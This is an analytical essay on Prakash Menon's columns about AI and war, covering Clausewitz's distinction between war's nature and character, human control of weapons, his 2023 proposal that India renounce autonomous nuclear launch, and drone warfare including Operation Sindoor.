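# Prakash Menon's columns on artificial intelligence and the character of war

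## Prakash Menon and the difference between war's nature and its character

Prakash Menon is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes on strategy, nuclear weapons and the running of India's armed forces. Some of his newspaper columns discuss artificial intelligence, and the question they raise depends on a distinction that military writers draw from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831): war has a nature, which stays the same, and a character, which changes with each period's weapons, organisation and society. Few people dispute that AI is changing war's character. Whether it also changes war's nature is harder to answer, and depends a good deal on how one defines "nature".

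### Career and posts

Menon joined the army in 1972 and served for nearly forty years. He commanded counter-insurgency operations in north, central and south Kashmir, held a senior staff post at the army's Northern Command and headed the National Defence College in New Delhi, according to the Takshashila Institution's staff page, *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon*. He retired in 2011 and became military adviser at the National Security Council Secretariat. India Strategic, in *Lt Gen NS Raja Subramani Appointed Military Adviser*, describes the secretariat as the council's operational arm, working under the National Security Adviser and coordinating the ministries' contributions to security policy.

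Biographies of him differ slightly on how long he was adviser. The Toda Peace Institute's profile, *Prakash Menon*, lists him in the post from May 2011 to 2017. Asia Centre Bangalore's *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon* (2024) lists him as officer on special duty in the same secretariat from 2015 to 2017, and the Takshashila page also dates that change to 2015. He most likely worked in the secretariat for about six years and held the adviser's title for the first four.

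Lt Gen Rajiv Ghai now holds the title of military adviser, which Menon once held. Ghai was appointed in June 2026, as The Week reported in *Ajit Doval's NSCS has a new military advisor* (2026), and had been director general of military operations during Operation Sindoor, India's operation against Pakistan of 7 to 10 May 2025. Menon directs the strategic studies programme at the Takshashila Institution, a policy research and teaching centre in Bangalore. Takshashila also lists him as professor emeritus at the Trans Disciplinary University and adjunct professor at the National Institute of Advanced Studies, both also in Bangalore. He therefore writes as a private citizen, but one who has seen how the Indian state makes its security decisions. His record is in command, staff work and strategy, and none of these biographies mentions work on computing.

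AI is also a small part of what he writes about. Toda calls his column for the Indian news site ThePrint weekly, but in *Lt General Prakash Menon*, the opinion aggregator QOSHE lists columns from July 2024 to January 2025 that are mostly two or three weeks apart. Asia Centre Bangalore's May 2024 list of his work has nearly 150 articles, most of them on China, Pakistan, nuclear policy, recruitment and the reorganisation of the three services. Only the May 2023 column on nuclear launch has AI in its title.

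### An earlier question about technology and war

Long before he wrote about AI, Menon studied how nuclear weapons change war, as he recounted in *India in the Nuclear Age*, an episode of the podcast The Seen and the Unseen. He was teaching at the army's staff college when India became a declared nuclear power in 1998. A visiting general held that the bomb would change nothing for the armed forces. Menon was the only person in the room to say that it would change a great deal, and he argued until the commandant told him to be quiet. He took two years of study leave to find out whether he was right. He then commanded a brigade in north Kashmir, and was there during Operation Parakram, the mobilisation of 2001–02. The army was planning for a big war of a kind that, according to his thesis, India and Pakistan could no longer fight, and the war did not come. He finished his doctorate in the early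 mornings while commanding a counter-insurgency force in south Kashmir.

The thesis grew into a book, *The Strategy Trap: India and Pakistan under the Nuclear Shadow* (2018). According to Chengappa's (2018) review, its last chapter contrasts conventional military thinking, in which a country prepares to fight and win, with nuclear thinking, in which it prepares so that no war takes place. Indian and Pakistani forces have to work with both, and the two conflict when either country tries to fight a limited war, large enough to punish the other but small enough to stay below the nuclear threshold.

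Reviewers have emphasised different parts of this argument. Arjun Subramaniam (2019), a retired air vice marshal, stresses Menon's conviction that there is room below the threshold for a limited war. Tanvi Kulkarni, in her review for The Wire, agrees that Menon concedes this, but she gives more weight to his doubt that India could gain anything lasting from one, such as an end to Pakistani support for terrorism. Her reading fits better with the podcast, where Menon says that the usefulness of force has come into question. She quotes his warning that limited war in practice means "the primacy of military realities over political objectives", so that events in the field begin to determine the purpose for which a government is using force. The book's practical advice follows from that worry. According to Takshashila's summary of *The Strategy Trap*, Menon wants the army to destroy targets from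 a distance instead of capturing territory, and wants political leaders to treat the alerting of nuclear weapons as a line beyond which they may lose control.

Menon draws on Clausewitz throughout, as Kulkarni notes. He also thinks Indian officers get too little of this kind of theory. In the abstract of a lecture that RSIS (2014) hosted in Singapore, he complained that their education concentrates on tactics and is much weaker on strategy.

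### Clausewitz's account of war

Clausewitz fought against Napoleon and left *On War* unfinished when he died; his widow Marie began publishing it in 1832. He starts by comparing war to a wrestling match on a larger scale, in which each side uses physical force to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. In Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation, war is "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". Considered in isolation, this contest should lead both sides to use all the force they have, because whoever holds back is at the mercy of an opponent who does not.

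Real wars rarely go so far, and most of the theory explains why. States fight for an aim, and the value they place on it determines how much effort they will spend and for how long. When the effort exceeds that value, they should drop the aim and make peace. This is what Clausewitz means by calling war a continuation of policy by other means. Policy starts the war and continues to shape operations until the fighting ends, as far as the violence allows.

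Friction is his name for everything that separates war on paper from war in the field. Orders go astray, roads turn to mud, and a tired battalion arrives at dusk when the plan needed it at noon. Each of these problems is trivial, but together they make the simplest thing difficult. Nobody can calculate them in advance, because they come from chance and from the large number of people involved. Commanders also receive many false or contradictory reports, which makes matters worse. Later writers call this the fog of war.

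Clausewitz describes war as what translators usually call a trinity of passion (hatred and enmity), chance and probability, and reason, which enters because war serves policy. He connects passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and reason with the government. The proportions vary from war to war, and he warns against any theory that leaves one out or tries to fix the ratio between them.

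The distinction between war's "nature" and its "character" comes partly from Clausewitz's later readers. In the German text, he compares war to a chameleon because it changes its *Natur* a little in every case. He also distinguishes war's objective nature from its subjective nature, which is the means with which people fight. Modern writers call the subjective nature "character". Menon keeps the word "objective". In *India must prepare for these 3 wars before tackling China, Pakistan threat*, a column in ThePrint from about early 2023, he defines war as "organised violence applied to achieve political purposes" and adds that this "objective nature does not change", whatever the type of war. He defines warfare as the methods by which people apply the violence. In his account, warfare shapes the character of war, which changes often, mainly because of human agency and technology.

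His formula is shorter than Clausewitz's. It includes violence and purpose but omits chance and friction, though his book gives them a large part. They are worth restoring in a discussion of AI, because enthusiasts hope the technology will remove uncertainty.

### What the railway changed

Railways greatly changed the character of war without changing its nature. In the summer of 1870, Prussia and its German allies moved more than 450,000 men to the French frontier by rail in under three weeks, far faster than the men could have marched. Armies grew accordingly, permanent general staffs took over planning and worked from timetables, and a state that mobilised a week late could lose the opening campaign.

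Yet every part of Clausewitz's description still fits that war. Bismarck wanted a united Germany under Prussia, and quarrelled with the generals when their operations seemed to endanger that goal. Passion kept the French fighting for months after the Germans had captured their emperor. Friction persisted in new forms. Supplies piled up at railheads because horses still had to haul them the rest of the way, and one French general reached Belfort by train and telegraphed that he could find neither his brigade nor his divisional commander.

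August 1914 is a harder case. Kaiser Wilhelm II, believing for a few hours that Britain would keep France out of the war, told his chief of staff, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a move, because the whole plan, including the train schedules, was for an attack in the west. The historian A. J. P. Taylor later wrote of a "war by timetable". If he was right, a technology had come close to taking the decision away from the people who were supposed to make it. But Wilhelm did hold up the advance into Luxembourg that evening, until a message from London cleared up the misunderstanding, and people had drawn up the plan without an alternative. The timetables narrowed the policy options, but people still made the decisions.

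### Speed, sight and human control

AI chiefly changes how armies handle information and pick targets, as the railway changed how they moved troops. Soldiers measure this change by the decision cycle, the sequence of observing, judging, deciding and acting that each side repeats in combat. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, an American air force officer, who called the steps observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster acts before its opponent has understood the situation, and the opponent then responds to a situation that has already passed. But speed helps only if the observing and judging are sound, because a faster cycle that starts from false reports produces mistakes faster.

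Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the work of finding and tracking the enemy, is the first step of the cycle. Satellites, radars, drones and intercepted signals produce far more material than analysts can look at, so armed forces use software to find, for example, a single vehicle in hours of film. A sensor is of little use if its report cannot reach a weapon in time. In its lessons from Operation Sindoor, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) rates persistent ISR as an important need and the networking of platforms, such as India's integrated air defence system, as even more critical.

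A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a person directs the group rather than each machine. If one drone is lost, another takes over its task. Drones that only follow pre-set routes are a salvo, however many there are. *Indian Airpower in the Age of Denial*, from the Indian institute CAPSS, lists swarms separately from loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until a target is found and then destroy it by crashing into it. It argues that India, which is short of crewed fighter squadrons, can build up numbers over the next decade only with unmanned systems, including swarms and loitering munitions.

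People can control weapons to varying degrees. With a human "in the loop", the weapon strikes only what a person has approved. With a human "on the loop", the machine chooses and fires unless a supervisor stops it. Some warships defend themselves against missiles this way because the crew has only seconds to respond and cannot approve each burst. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after launch. This last arrangement is decades old. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that predates the present wave of AI, searches an area for radar signals and dives on their source. In practice, people can have less control than these labels suggest. An officer who has to approve dozens of machine-made recommendations an hour is formally in the loop but may do little more than press a button.

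### What would count as a change of nature

Much of what armies expect from AI concerns war's character. If targeting takes minutes instead of hours, the same governments still use violence for the same ends. Cheap weapons may let a militia hurt a state it could not hurt before. That would change who can fight and how much fighting costs, but each side would still want something from the other.

War's nature would change only if war lost one of the things that Clausewitz and Menon find in every war. It would lose its political purpose if force began or continued without any person or government wanting to achieve anything by it, for instance if two automated defence systems responded to each other's moves until they had started a war that nobody ordered. Humans would lose control over the use of force if machines decided whether to fight or escalate and people could no longer reverse the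 decision. Uncertainty would disappear if one side could know where the enemy was and what he would do next. This seems the least likely of the three, because the enemy also has machines and every reason to hide and deceive.

The phrase "the decision to use force" is ambiguous because it covers several decisions. A cabinet decides to go to war, a commander decides to attack tonight, and a person or machine decides to hit a particular truck. The Harpy takes over only the last decision, so by this test it belongs to war's character. There is no agreed point at which delegating lower-level decisions amounts to losing control of the higher ones. Menon's account of nuclear war raises the same difficulty without involving AI. In the ThePrint column, he expects such a war to grow out of a smaller one through misjudgement, miscommunication and misperception. That would be organised violence on the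 largest scale, but it is hard to say what political purpose it would serve.

Military writers disagree about whether the old doctrine still holds. An essay in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, on the army's year of "technology absorption", 2024, argues that war's "immutable nature" is a better guide than its changing character to how long wars will last and what they are for. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence site, reports that AI has led many to doubt that war's nature is unchanging, but argues that war remains a human business of violence, chance and friction. Akshat Upadhyay's *Amid Changing Nature and Character of War* (2023), a paper for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, argues instead that the nature of war has also changed over the past decade. Part of the dispute is about definitions. The foreword to a US Army War College monograph by Daniel Maurer points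 out that there is no consensus on what war is, and a writer who defines its nature loosely enough can fit any development inside it. If everything a system does counts as "political" because a government switched it on years earlier, then no machine could ever change the nature of war, and we learn nothing from the claim that none has.

That kind of escape is hardest with nuclear weapons, because a machine that fires a nuclear missile has made all the larger decisions at once, while one that picks out a truck leaves them where they were.

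## The 2023 call to bar AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself

Menon's ThePrint column of 16 May 2023, *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons*, concerned launches decided by a machine without any person's authorisation. Going by the title, he wanted India to make a single public promise about this use of AI. Three days later, in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, the strategist Bharat Karnad attacked him for wanting to give up AI throughout India's nuclear forces, which would be a far bigger step.

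### The argument of the column

The occasion was the twenty-fifth anniversary of the nuclear tests that India and then Pakistan carried out in May 1998. (Menon counts six Indian tests and seven Pakistani ones; the usual figures are five and six.) A year later the two countries fought at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir. Menon writes that they "hardly had any operational nuclear weapons capability" at the time, but he thinks the weapons helped to keep the war small, though he cannot say how much. On this view, even a few half-ready bombs can deter, because leaders fear what might happen.

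A reworded version, published by Bharat Express under the same title, continues the argument. Since 1998 the nuclear danger has spread from India and Pakistan to India and China. China helped Pakistan build its bomb, so Chinese advances affect India both directly and through Pakistan. New technologies, including AI, quantum computing, cyber tools, robotics and hypersonic missiles, are now adding to the tension over borders that nobody seems able to settle. Menon worries that most of these could affect nuclear weapons, the missiles that carry them, surveillance, and command and control, and so reduce the ability of India's arsenal to survive an enemy's first strike and still hit back. The same technologies also help the defender, so each advance provokes another in an endless race.

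Menon argues that India must develop these technologies and build them into its arsenal while keeping its doctrine that nuclear weapons have a political use but no military one. He expects this to require money, cooperation between civilians and soldiers, domestic industry and help from friendly countries. Given this argument and the title, the declaration would be a single limit on a modernisation programme that he supports.

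His reasons for proposing the declaration are less certain. According to Karnad's mocking summary, Menon expected it to set an example to all countries, confirm India's moral standing and give India the lead in a new area of arms control. A commenter on Karnad's post complained that the column's only reason was that the United States had already done the same. Both were hostile, and their accounts are hard to reconcile because India could not easily take the lead if the United States had acted first.

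Menon had described the underlying danger in more detail seven months earlier, in the journal paper *The China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma and Accidental War* (2022). He argued that deliberate nuclear attack is unlikely because leaders accept that nobody can win a nuclear war. He feared an accident more. In his scenario, a terrorist attack in India sets off public anger and a military response. Friction and chance then cause politicians to lose control of events until both sides put their nuclear weapons on alert, which makes an unintended exchange more likely. He thought the greatest risk came from high alert levels, and above all from launch on warning, in which a country fires when its sensors indicate an attack, before anything has landed. Warning systems malfunction through technical failure, human error or both, and they are natural targets in a conventional war. AI appears in the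 paper as a tool for manipulating opinion, but his worry about sensors applies equally to software that interprets their data.

### Warning, advice and launch

AI could be used in at least three parts of a nuclear force, each with different risks. One is early warning, where software sorts data from satellites and radars and judges whether a flash of heat is a missile. Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* describes two false alarms that people had to correct. In 1983 a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket off Norway for an attack, and Boris Yeltsin had the nuclear briefcase in front of him before the mistake became clear. The article suggests that both episodes might have ended differently if AI had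 determined the response.

That is a good reason to require a human decision between a warning and a launch, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of warning systems altogether. The satellite in 1983 had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines, and better software might have recognised the difference. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, a judgement about people that no heat sensor could supply. A more serious problem is that no large missile attack has ever happened, so builders have to train a system on tests and simulations and cannot know how often it would be wrong in a real crisis.

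A second use of AI is to advise leaders. A system might combine intelligence reports, estimate whether the enemy is about to attack and rank the possible responses. The leader still decides, but largely from what the system has selected. Few people who had ten minutes to decide and were shown a 96 per cent chance of attack would ask how the system calculated that figure.

In autonomous launch, the machine's output fires the weapon and nobody has a chance to correct it. Menon's title covers only this use. An Indian prime minister who ordered a strike after a false AI warning and bad AI advice would still have kept the promise. The promise would also leave out automated systems in conventional forces that might cause a nuclear crisis. APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network that works on nuclear risk, describes one such path between India and Pakistan, in which one side blames the wrong party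 for a drone strike and automated air defences respond before anyone has corrected the mistake.

### Why no first use buys time

India's cabinet adopted the current nuclear doctrine in January 2003. The doctrine commits India to no first use, meaning it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, but keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack. Only the civilian political leadership can authorise a strike.

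A government that plans to retaliate after an attack has little reason to fire on a warning. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, L the loss from waiting if it is (the weapons the enemy destroys on the ground) and W the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Firing at once makes sense only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W. If the warning is 95 per cent likely to be true, L would have to be more than a nineteenth of W. If enough mobile missiles and submarines survive to hit back, L is small, while W may be the destruction of both countries. India can therefore wait. This also removes the usual argument for automation, that missiles between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes, before a cabinet could deliberate.

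The calculation changes if L grows. Carnegie Endowment (2022) rated nuclear stability between India and China as relatively high, but warned that more accurate Chinese missiles could threaten the survival of India's deterrent, depending on how many China deploys and how well India hides its reserves. AI that searches satellite images for missile launchers would make hiding harder. Rear Admiral Raja Menon, a retired naval officer who also writes for ThePrint, argued in 2026 that deterrence works only while the adversary believes in it, and that India should re-examine the wording of its 2003 nuclear doctrine if technology is weakening that belief. A promise of no first use does not settle the matter. China has kept to that policy since 1964, yet Menon noted American reports that it was moving towards launch on warning.

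India's promise of no first use may also not be absolute. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote of a "potential gray area" in a passage that South Asian Voices quotes. He said India might find it useful to strike first at a nuclear state that had declared it would use its weapons, if India were certain that the launch was imminent. Stimson Center replies that his other passages reinforce no first use, which seems fair, since he was describing an exception. But that certainty would have to come from surveillance, and increasingly from software, so an error in early warning could lead India to start the war.

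A country that will only retaliate must still convince its enemy that someone will be alive to give the order, even after a strike that kills the leadership. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, once the leadership had activated it in a crisis, it monitored the links to the high command and looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If the links failed and it detected explosions, authority passed to a few officers in a bunker, who could send the launch order to the surviving missiles. Replacing those officers with software would make retaliation even more certain. No first use therefore weakens the argument that autonomous launch is needed for speed, but it does not weaken the argument that autonomous launch ensures retaliation if the leadership is killed, and may strengthen it.

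India can also rely on people to ensure retaliation if its leaders are killed. Its cabinet said in 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliatory strikes. Since retaliation need not be immediate, the successors would have time to establish what had happened. An automatic system would make retaliation more certain, but it could also launch by accident, for example if an earthquake and a communications failure occurred during a crisis. If India promised never to use such a system, it would have to keep the human successors safe and in contact with the weapons, which is expensive but necessary for any retaliatory force.

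### Karnad's reply

Karnad, of the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi, was a member of India's first National Security Advisory Board and of the group that drafted its nuclear doctrine. He wants India to resume thermonuclear testing and to build tactical nuclear weapons, which have small yields and are intended for the battlefield. Menon had argued against tactical weapons in April 2023, and much of the post is about that argument. Karnad is also very rude, calling the AI column "dross". He claims that military advisers such as Menon had no part in nuclear decisions.

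Behind the abuse, Karnad makes a serious complaint that India has a habit of "giving up leverage before acquiring it". His main example is Jawaharlal Nehru, who campaigned against atmospheric nuclear tests and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left India only the more expensive option of testing underground. Nehru also declined to test after India acquired the means to separate plutonium in 1964, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left India outside the recognised nuclear powers. In Karnad's view, Atal Bihari Vajpayee's 1998 moratorium on testing came before India had a working hydrogen bomb. He argues that a promise about AI would repeat the error with a technology that India had barely begun to develop.

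Karnad adds that nobody yet knows what AI's military uses will be, and that even China and the United States were being cautious. *Impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2020), a volume of South Asian perspectives from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), partly supports the first point. According to the volume, it was not yet fully clear how states would use these technologies, but nuclear-armed states undoubtedly wanted to exploit them. Finally, Karnad thinks Menon exaggerates India's influence, since India's good example would not lead other countries to change their forces.

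Most of this criticism does not apply to what the column proposed. Karnad quotes its title correctly but then describes a proposal that AI should play "no part in India's nuclear deterrence systems and posture". Menon wanted India to build new technologies, including AI, into its arsenal. The objection about unknown uses is sound against a ban on AI in early warning or communications, where the technology may prove valuable. It has little force against a ban on autonomous launch, because uncertainty about how a system behaves is a reason to keep it away from an irreversible decision.

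The argument about leverage does not transfer well either. Nuclear tests gave other countries a capability that India needed for its own deterrent. It is hard to see what India could gain by keeping open the option of letting a machine start a nuclear war, especially as its doctrine reserves that decision for elected leaders. Karnad could have answered Menon's proposal by arguing that a country with a small arsenal and close enemies might one day want an automatic system in case its leaders were killed, but he does not argue this in the post. Perhaps India could also have traded its promise for a matching one from Pakistan or China instead of giving it away.

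Karnad's argument about influence is stronger. The United States, Britain and France had committed themselves in 2022 to human control over nuclear use, so India would have been following them, though it might have been the first nuclear power in Asia to do so. Menon had written in 2022 that "unilateral policy changes by national leaders" could not stop the forces driving the arms race, and that change required trust, which was scarce. He proposed a global no-first-use treaty instead. Foreign governments also cannot inspect the software in an Indian command post, so Pakistan would have to take the promise on trust. And India has less reason than Pakistan to fire early. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* points out that India, as the larger country with a no-first-use doctrine, has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear, while Pakistan's leaders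 are tempted to manipulate nuclear fear. An Indian declaration might still be worth making so that India's own engineers and officers would know what not to build.

### Declarations since 2023

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India has since taken much the same position. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray, Permanent Representative of India to the Conference on Disarmament* (2025), Ray told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 15 October 2025 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated the sentence in February 2026. In October 2026 the member of parliament Manish Tewari, speaking for India in the same committee, said that humans "should" take such decisions, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use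 of nuclear weapons commitment…* (2026). Ray described what India itself will do, while Tewari stated a principle for all countries. Together, their statements meet most of what the title of Menon's column called for, although nothing suggests that the column led to them.

India has been less willing to accept a rule written by others. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence…* (2025), on AI in the systems that states use to command their nuclear forces. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of these systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also names dangers that arise well before launch, including false outputs, bias towards trusting the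 machine and less time to respond.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS (2026) records that India abstained, as did China and Pakistan. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Three of the opponents had already promised human control in their own words, and the resolution cites the French and British promise. The American vote fitted a wider policy, as Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime".

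In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) interprets India's abstention as a concern about process. In this reading, India agrees with the aim but wants rules negotiated by all states, including nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is consistent with India's record on disarmament. India may also have abstained because of the text's scope. It has promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the Assembly asks for human control over all command and communications systems, and for states to publish policies on how they will ensure it. A government could accept human control over the decision and still want freedom to use AI in warning and advice.

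India prefers to deal with the time pressure directly. Its annual resolution on reducing nuclear danger, tabled since 1998, calls on states to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert. The Assembly passed it in 2025 by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). In 2022, Menon also wanted lower alert levels, which would help whether the false alarm came from a radar, a tired officer or an algorithm.

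*A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from Menon's own Takshashila Institution, goes further than his title on one point. It recommends that every country exclude lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from its nuclear force. That would rule out, for example, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that found its own way to a target, even if a president had ordered its launch.

Governments have yet to agree on what human control means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or about terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control", and says this holds back common standards. In one state, the leader might study the raw radar data with advisers, while in another an officer has ninety seconds to confirm a recommendation. Both states could truthfully say that a human makes the decision.

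## The columns on speed, surveillance, drones and India's armed forces

Menon's other columns on military technology are about drones. He wrote two after an attack on an Indian air base in June 2021 and a third in February 2024 about a purchase from the United States. He hardly mentions AI by name in them, but he discusses swarms and returns often to what a new weapon can achieve politically, which matters just as much for AI.

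### The Jammu attack of June 2021

Two explosions hit the Indian Air Force's base at Jammu on the night of 26–27 June 2021. One made a hole in a roof and the other went off harmlessly in the open. A drone had apparently carried the explosives. The base is only 14 kilometres from the Line of Control, which separates the Indian and Pakistani parts of Kashmir. In his Deccan Herald column *The Jammu attack may also be another round*, Menon called the damage minimal but thought that drone warfare "seems to have come of age".

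Menon's evidence came from abroad. In September 2019 drones damaged two Saudi oil installations and briefly disrupted the world's oil supply, and in 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia with the help of armed Turkish drones. Both examples are weaker than they look. He describes the Saudi attack as a swarm sent by the Houthis of Yemen, but UN investigators doubted that the Houthis had launched it, and the drones seem to have flown pre-set routes, which would make them a salvo rather than a swarm. In the Armenian war, drones destroyed many tanks and air defence systems, some of them very old, but the fighting ended only after Azerbaijani infantry had taken the hill town of Shusha.

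A second column, *India must strike to deter* in ThePrint, is more about the weapon itself. A small drone carries perhaps a couple of kilograms of explosive, but the size of the explosion hardly matters to a terrorist, who wants fear and publicity. The drone flies low and is hard to detect, and India has far more possible targets than it can guard. Menon thought that even the United States had no adequate defence and that finding one might take several years.

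If India cannot stop the drones, it has to deter whoever sends them. Menon wants forces that can "strike without posturing", hitting Pakistan at short notice, and he includes cyber attack as another option. As in his book, he would drop the idea of large battles to capture territory, because the purpose is to inflict pain while protecting India. He also wants the government to judge each attack separately and choose a response that fits its policy.

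The column's most useful distinction is between tactical success, which means defeating the enemy's forces, and strategic success, which means using that defeat to advance a policy. Menon's example is the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani near Baghdad in 2020. The strike succeeded tactically, but Iran then pressed the Iraqi government to expel foreign troops, and small drones hit American bases more often, so Menon judges the killing counterproductive. Better software might have found Soleimani sooner, but killing him would still have been counterproductive.

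The two columns are hard to reconcile. In the Deccan Herald, Menon suspects that Pakistan's generals wanted to provoke an Indian strike because they need Pakistanis to keep fearing India. In ThePrint, he writes that any policy other than keeping the option to strike benefits Pakistan. But if he is right about the generals, a strike may give them what they want. He could answer that they expected a muted strike, since China was already pressing India's northern border, and that a harder one would hurt them more than it helped. But a harder strike also raises the risk of escalation, which he admits is always present. India also may not know whom to strike, because militants could have launched the drone from Indian soil.

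### The American drones and the Indian ones

By February 2024 India was buying 31 MQ-9B drones, large armed aircraft that can stay up for more than a day. In *India can be a major drone hub*, Menon (2024) asked whether India could have done more with some of the money by building small drones of its own. He gives the cost as Rs 2.5 lakh crore (about $30 billion), which is roughly eight times too high. India signed the contract that October for about Rs 32,000 crore. His question is still reasonable at the lower price, since each aircraft costs about Rs 1,000 crore.

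Menon argues that small weapons are getting better at destroying large ones. Ships and tanks carry a limited number of interceptors, and a swarm of drones can use them up. If a ship has 40 interceptors and each stops one drone, the forty-first drone gets through. But small drones cannot carry the heavier missiles, so Menon wants a mix of large and small weapons.

Two months later Iran launched about 320 drones and missiles at Israel, which stopped nearly all of them with American and allied help. Menon's colleague Nitin Pai concluded in a piece for the newspaper Mint, which appears in the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary*, that missile defence had matured but was costly. A rich defender with several hours' warning can evidently cope with an attack of this size, but India may find such a defence harder to afford. In November 2026 India's chief of defence staff, N. S. Raja Subramani, was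 still discussing cheap drones and million-dollar missiles, according to Outlook India's *Modern Warfare Explained* (2026).

Most of the 2024 column is about money and procedure. India's state laboratories can build prototypes but often fail to get them into service. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) began work on TAPAS, a large surveillance drone, in 2011 with Rs 1,540 crore. The drone flew about 200 tests but apparently never met the services' requirements, and DRDO closed the project after an Israeli design, the Hermes 900, became available from a joint venture in Hyderabad. Menon calls the closure a major setback. Private firms hesitate because the defence ministry would be their only customer unless they could export their drones or sell them to civilians. Menon wants the government to lend to these firms, budget more for buying their products, and accept that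 some projects will fail. He expects auditors to get in the way because they care more about procedure than results.

Menon's emphasis had changed since 2021, when he warned that panic about drones should not obscure their "restricted potential for destruction". He now wrote of their growing lethality and saw it as an opportunity for India. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the difference. His underlying views had changed little, though. He still thought small drones were less destructive than missiles, and he had already complained in 2021 that new rules could stifle civilian drone use.

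### Operation Sindoor

Operation Sindoor was close to what Menon had recommended after the Jammu attack. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April 2025. On 7 May India hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir from a distance, without trying to take ground. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's publicity office, states that the air force "bypassed and jammed" Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and completed the mission in 23 minutes. But the strikes came fifteen days after the Pahalgam attack, and faster software would not have saved much of that time, because the government also had to decide what it wanted and prepare for Pakistan's reply.

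That account of the mission omits the aircraft India lost. At the end of May, General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, admitted losses but gave no number. In June, Captain Shiv Kumar, India's defence attaché in Indonesia, told a seminar that India lost the aircraft because political leaders had ordered the air force not to attack Pakistani military bases or air defences. The Indian embassy complained that the press had taken his remarks out of context, but also described India's response as non-escalatory.

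Air forces usually start by destroying the radars and missiles that threaten their aircraft. India left these alone on the first night and hit buildings that it said militants used, so that Pakistan could treat the matter as closed. Pakistan did not, and India then attacked Pakistan's air defences. India had planned its first strikes to keep the war small and, if Kumar is right, lost aircraft as a result. This is a good modern example of what Clausewitz meant by policy continuing to shape operations.

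India began using loitering munitions on the second day, when it sent Israeli-made Harops against air defence radars. It announced that it had knocked out a system at Lahore, while Pakistan claimed to have shot down dozens of the Harops. Even a Harop that fails can be useful, since a radar that switches on to track it reveals its own position. On 10 May India struck Pakistani air bases with far heavier weapons, including the BrahMos cruise missile, and the two sides stopped fighting that afternoon. The drones helped open the way for the missiles, which did most of the damage, and this supports Menon's case for a mix.

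Pakistan's drones achieved less. By India's count, 300 to 400 of them crossed on the night of 8–9 May, many probably to make Indian radars reveal their positions, and air defences stopped most of them. *Drone Awakening* (2025), an editorial in The Statesman, notes that neither country had used drones against the other on this scale before. There is little sign that the drones operated as true swarms, so the operation is weaker evidence about Menon's worry that swarms will overwhelm large platforms. Deccan Herald's *Their wars, our lessons* gives another reason to keep the tanks, guns, ships and aircraft. It argues that new technologies can kill and destroy but do not break the will of a resilient enemy, and that an army needs staying power.

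General Chauhan was more hopeful than Menon is in his book about what such operations can achieve. Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) quotes him as saying in August 2025 that governments were readier to use force because "political objectives today can be achieved by short duration conflicts". He added that precision strikes make war less destructive because they do little collateral damage. If he is right, better weapons make war more likely. In Menon's terms, hitting nine sites is only a tactical success until Pakistan's support for terrorism declines.

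In November 2025 a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi. Investigators linked it to Jaish-e-Mohammed, whose headquarters India had struck in May during Operation Sindoor. One bombing does not prove that deterrence failed, since nobody can count the attacks that Sindoor prevented. It did test the doctrine officials had announced in May, that India would treat any future act of terror as an act of war. Menon had wanted India to judge each attack separately. India did not strike Pakistan after the bombing, so in practice it followed something closer to his advice.

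### Speed and surveillance

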